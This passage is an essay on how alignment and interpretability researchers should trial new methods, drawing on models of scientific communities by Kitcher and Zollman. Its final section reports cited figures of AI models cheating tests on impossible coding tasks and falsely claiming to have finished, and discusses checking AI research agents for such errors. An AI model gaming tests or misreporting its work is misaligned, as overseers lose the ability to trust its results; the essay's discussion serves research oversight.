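In a comment on the DeepMind essay, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that asking for a path to impact steers people away from important science, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from less ambitious work. Neither counted the open-ended projects that led nowhere, so the examples of Newton and Darwin have the same weakness as the earlier lists of beautiful theories.

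In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao argues for trying to understand neural networks completely, partly because researchers who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. Gao also argues that this research provides its own feedback. For instance, researchers can switch off every part of a model that their explanation leaves out and see whether the behaviour they are explaining remains.

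Gao reports progress by this kind of test. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Gao's team trained new models designed to be easier to understand. Gao also says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. SAE researchers had feedback too, but they spent much of 2024 improving a score that wasn't very informative. So a researcher following Gao's approach still has to ask what a better score would let someone do or predict.

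The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should do open-ended work, though its members disagree about how many. The team thinks the field already has too much of this work because researchers enjoy it. It describes the two-week limit as a check-in, after which people can continue or try another approach to the same problem.

Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, whose team steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, is warier of relying on measurable tasks. Lindsey finds them useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. In one project Lindsey supervised, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, which let them ask measurable questions, such as whether strengthening it made the model harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week rule might have ended that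 project. The DeepMind team attributes the success of Lindsey's group partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and expects few of its readers to have both.

The trial calculation shows when the critics are right. If a method has a 20% chance of lasting, the two-week trial is worth running only if it passes at least 56% of the methods that last. If good but slow methods pass only 40% of the time, because two weeks is too short for them to produce results, the trial loses 2.3 weeks on average and rejects most of the methods worth having. A researcher considering such a method needs either a longer trial or an earlier sign of success, such as a correct prediction that simpler explanations don't make.

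### What suits one researcher may not suit the field

A method can be a bad bet for one researcher but a good one for the field. If the method in the example would save all its users a total of 400 weeks, committing to it at once gains the field an average of 0.2 × 400 − 26 = 54 weeks, even though the researcher loses an average of six.

The field also benefits when researchers don't all choose the same method. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and must choose between two methods. Each chemist sensibly picks the more promising one, so nobody tries the other, which is the one that works.

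In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed. Suppose there are 20 researchers, p is 50% for one method and 30% for the other, and k is 0.2. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is 49%. If 11 use it and nine use the other, the chance is about 70%, because by then an extra person adds little to the better method.

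Ambition can produce a similar split. If everyone on the winning team has an equal chance of a prize, some people will leave the crowded method for one with fewer rivals. With these numbers they would settle at 14 and six, which gives the field a 68% chance of success. But the split may not happen if a method needs several people before it makes any progress, because nobody gains by being the first to switch. Kitcher suggests that a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once may help, and alignment mentors might be able to do the same.

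Kitcher also assumes that people know how likely each method is to succeed and can recognise a correct answer. Neither assumption holds for deception detectors, so researchers can't use his model to work out how many people should work on each method. The model still gives them a reason to count how many others are already working on a method they are considering.

Dividing people between methods helps only if they don't all give up on the better one too soon. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that doesn't show *Helicobacter pylori* well. The idea that bacteria cause ulcers attracted little attention for the next 20 years, although it was correct. Two researchers who helped to establish it won a Nobel Prize in 2005. A later study of the medical literature questions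 how much of this neglect was due to Palmer.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled how a community can make this kind of mistake. In his model, scientists choose between two methods, use whichever looks better so far, and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If early results make the better method look worse, everyone may abandon it, and then nobody will produce the data that would correct the error.

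Suppose an old method solves 50% of problems and a new one solves 55%, but nobody knows the second figure. Five teams each try the new method on ten problems and drop it if it solves fewer than half. Each team has a 26% chance of wrongly dropping it, but the chance that all five do so is about 0.1%. If the teams pool their 50 results and decide together, they have about a 20% chance of dropping it, which would leave nobody working on it.

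Zollman (2007) found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, though it takes longer to reach the right answer. Zollman's 2010 paper adds that diversity has to be temporary and should not "stay around so long as to hinder the convergence to one action" (quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*). Limiting information or giving people extreme initial beliefs can preserve diversity, but doing both makes it last too long.

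*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) tested how general this is and found that the benefit of limited communication depends on the model's settings. In the five-team example, if the new method solved 80% of the problems, the pooled results would almost never mislead anyone, so keeping the teams apart would only slow them down. Real communities usually can't tell which situation they are in. The benefit of temporary diversity is more consistent across models, and *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that it explains why many different ways of organising a group work.

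Researchers shouldn't hide results for this reason. They can preserve some diversity by finishing their own trials before reading other people's verdicts. They can also publish failed trials in enough detail for others to judge how thorough the trials were. A failed two-week trial is a good reason for one person to move on, but other people shouldn't treat one failure as final, because the trial in the example rejects a fifth of the methods that last.

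### Using, improving or relying on the method

A researcher who wants a tool should spend most of the trial comparing the new method with the baseline on data from the real job. If the new method isn't clearly better, they have no reason to continue. The explanation matters less here, unless they will use the tool to draw conclusions about how a model works.

A researcher can keep working on a method that loses to the baseline, as long as they can find a cause for the loss that they can work on. The DeepMind team is most enthusiastic about new methods when standard ones have already failed at a worthwhile task and the researcher has worked out why. In one project the team supervised, researchers had to stop a model learning from a misleading clue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. They tried several methods that failed before they found one that worked. Judging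 the project by its first method would have ended it too early, so it makes sense to set a separate time limit for each attempt.

If a safety claim will depend on the method, passing a two-week trial is only a reason to begin a proper evaluation. The researcher should assume that the method is not good enough until people who didn't develop it have tried hard to make it fail. Running out of time to test it doesn't count in its favour. If nobody can build a convincing test, as may be true of deception detectors, developers shouldn't rely on the method, however well it did on the proxy task.

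### When AI agents run the trials

AI agents can already test many ideas in the time a person takes to test one. They are most useful if researchers use them to make trials harder to pass, for example by testing each method on more models and against more baselines. For a method with a 10% chance of lasting, running the trial in the table loses 3.1 weeks on average. If agents ran the trial and it took none of the researcher's time, the plan would still lose 1.1 weeks, because most of the methods that passed would not last. If the trial still took two weeks but let through only 10% of the methods that don't last, instead of 30%, the plan would gain 1.6 weeks.

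*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to check the agents' work. Agents trained to win human approval may make mistakes that people are especially bad at noticing, and agents built on the same model may share blind spots. An agent might also make a mistake that few people would, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name. The paper cites developers' own figures showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples.

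A researcher can guard against some of this by keeping the final test data away from the agents and slipping a few useless methods in among the real ones. If the agents report that a probe with random weights detects deception, the researcher knows not to trust their other results yet. Bowkis and colleagues also think it is hard to check whether an agent has chosen a worthwhile research direction, so for now people should still make that choice themselves.
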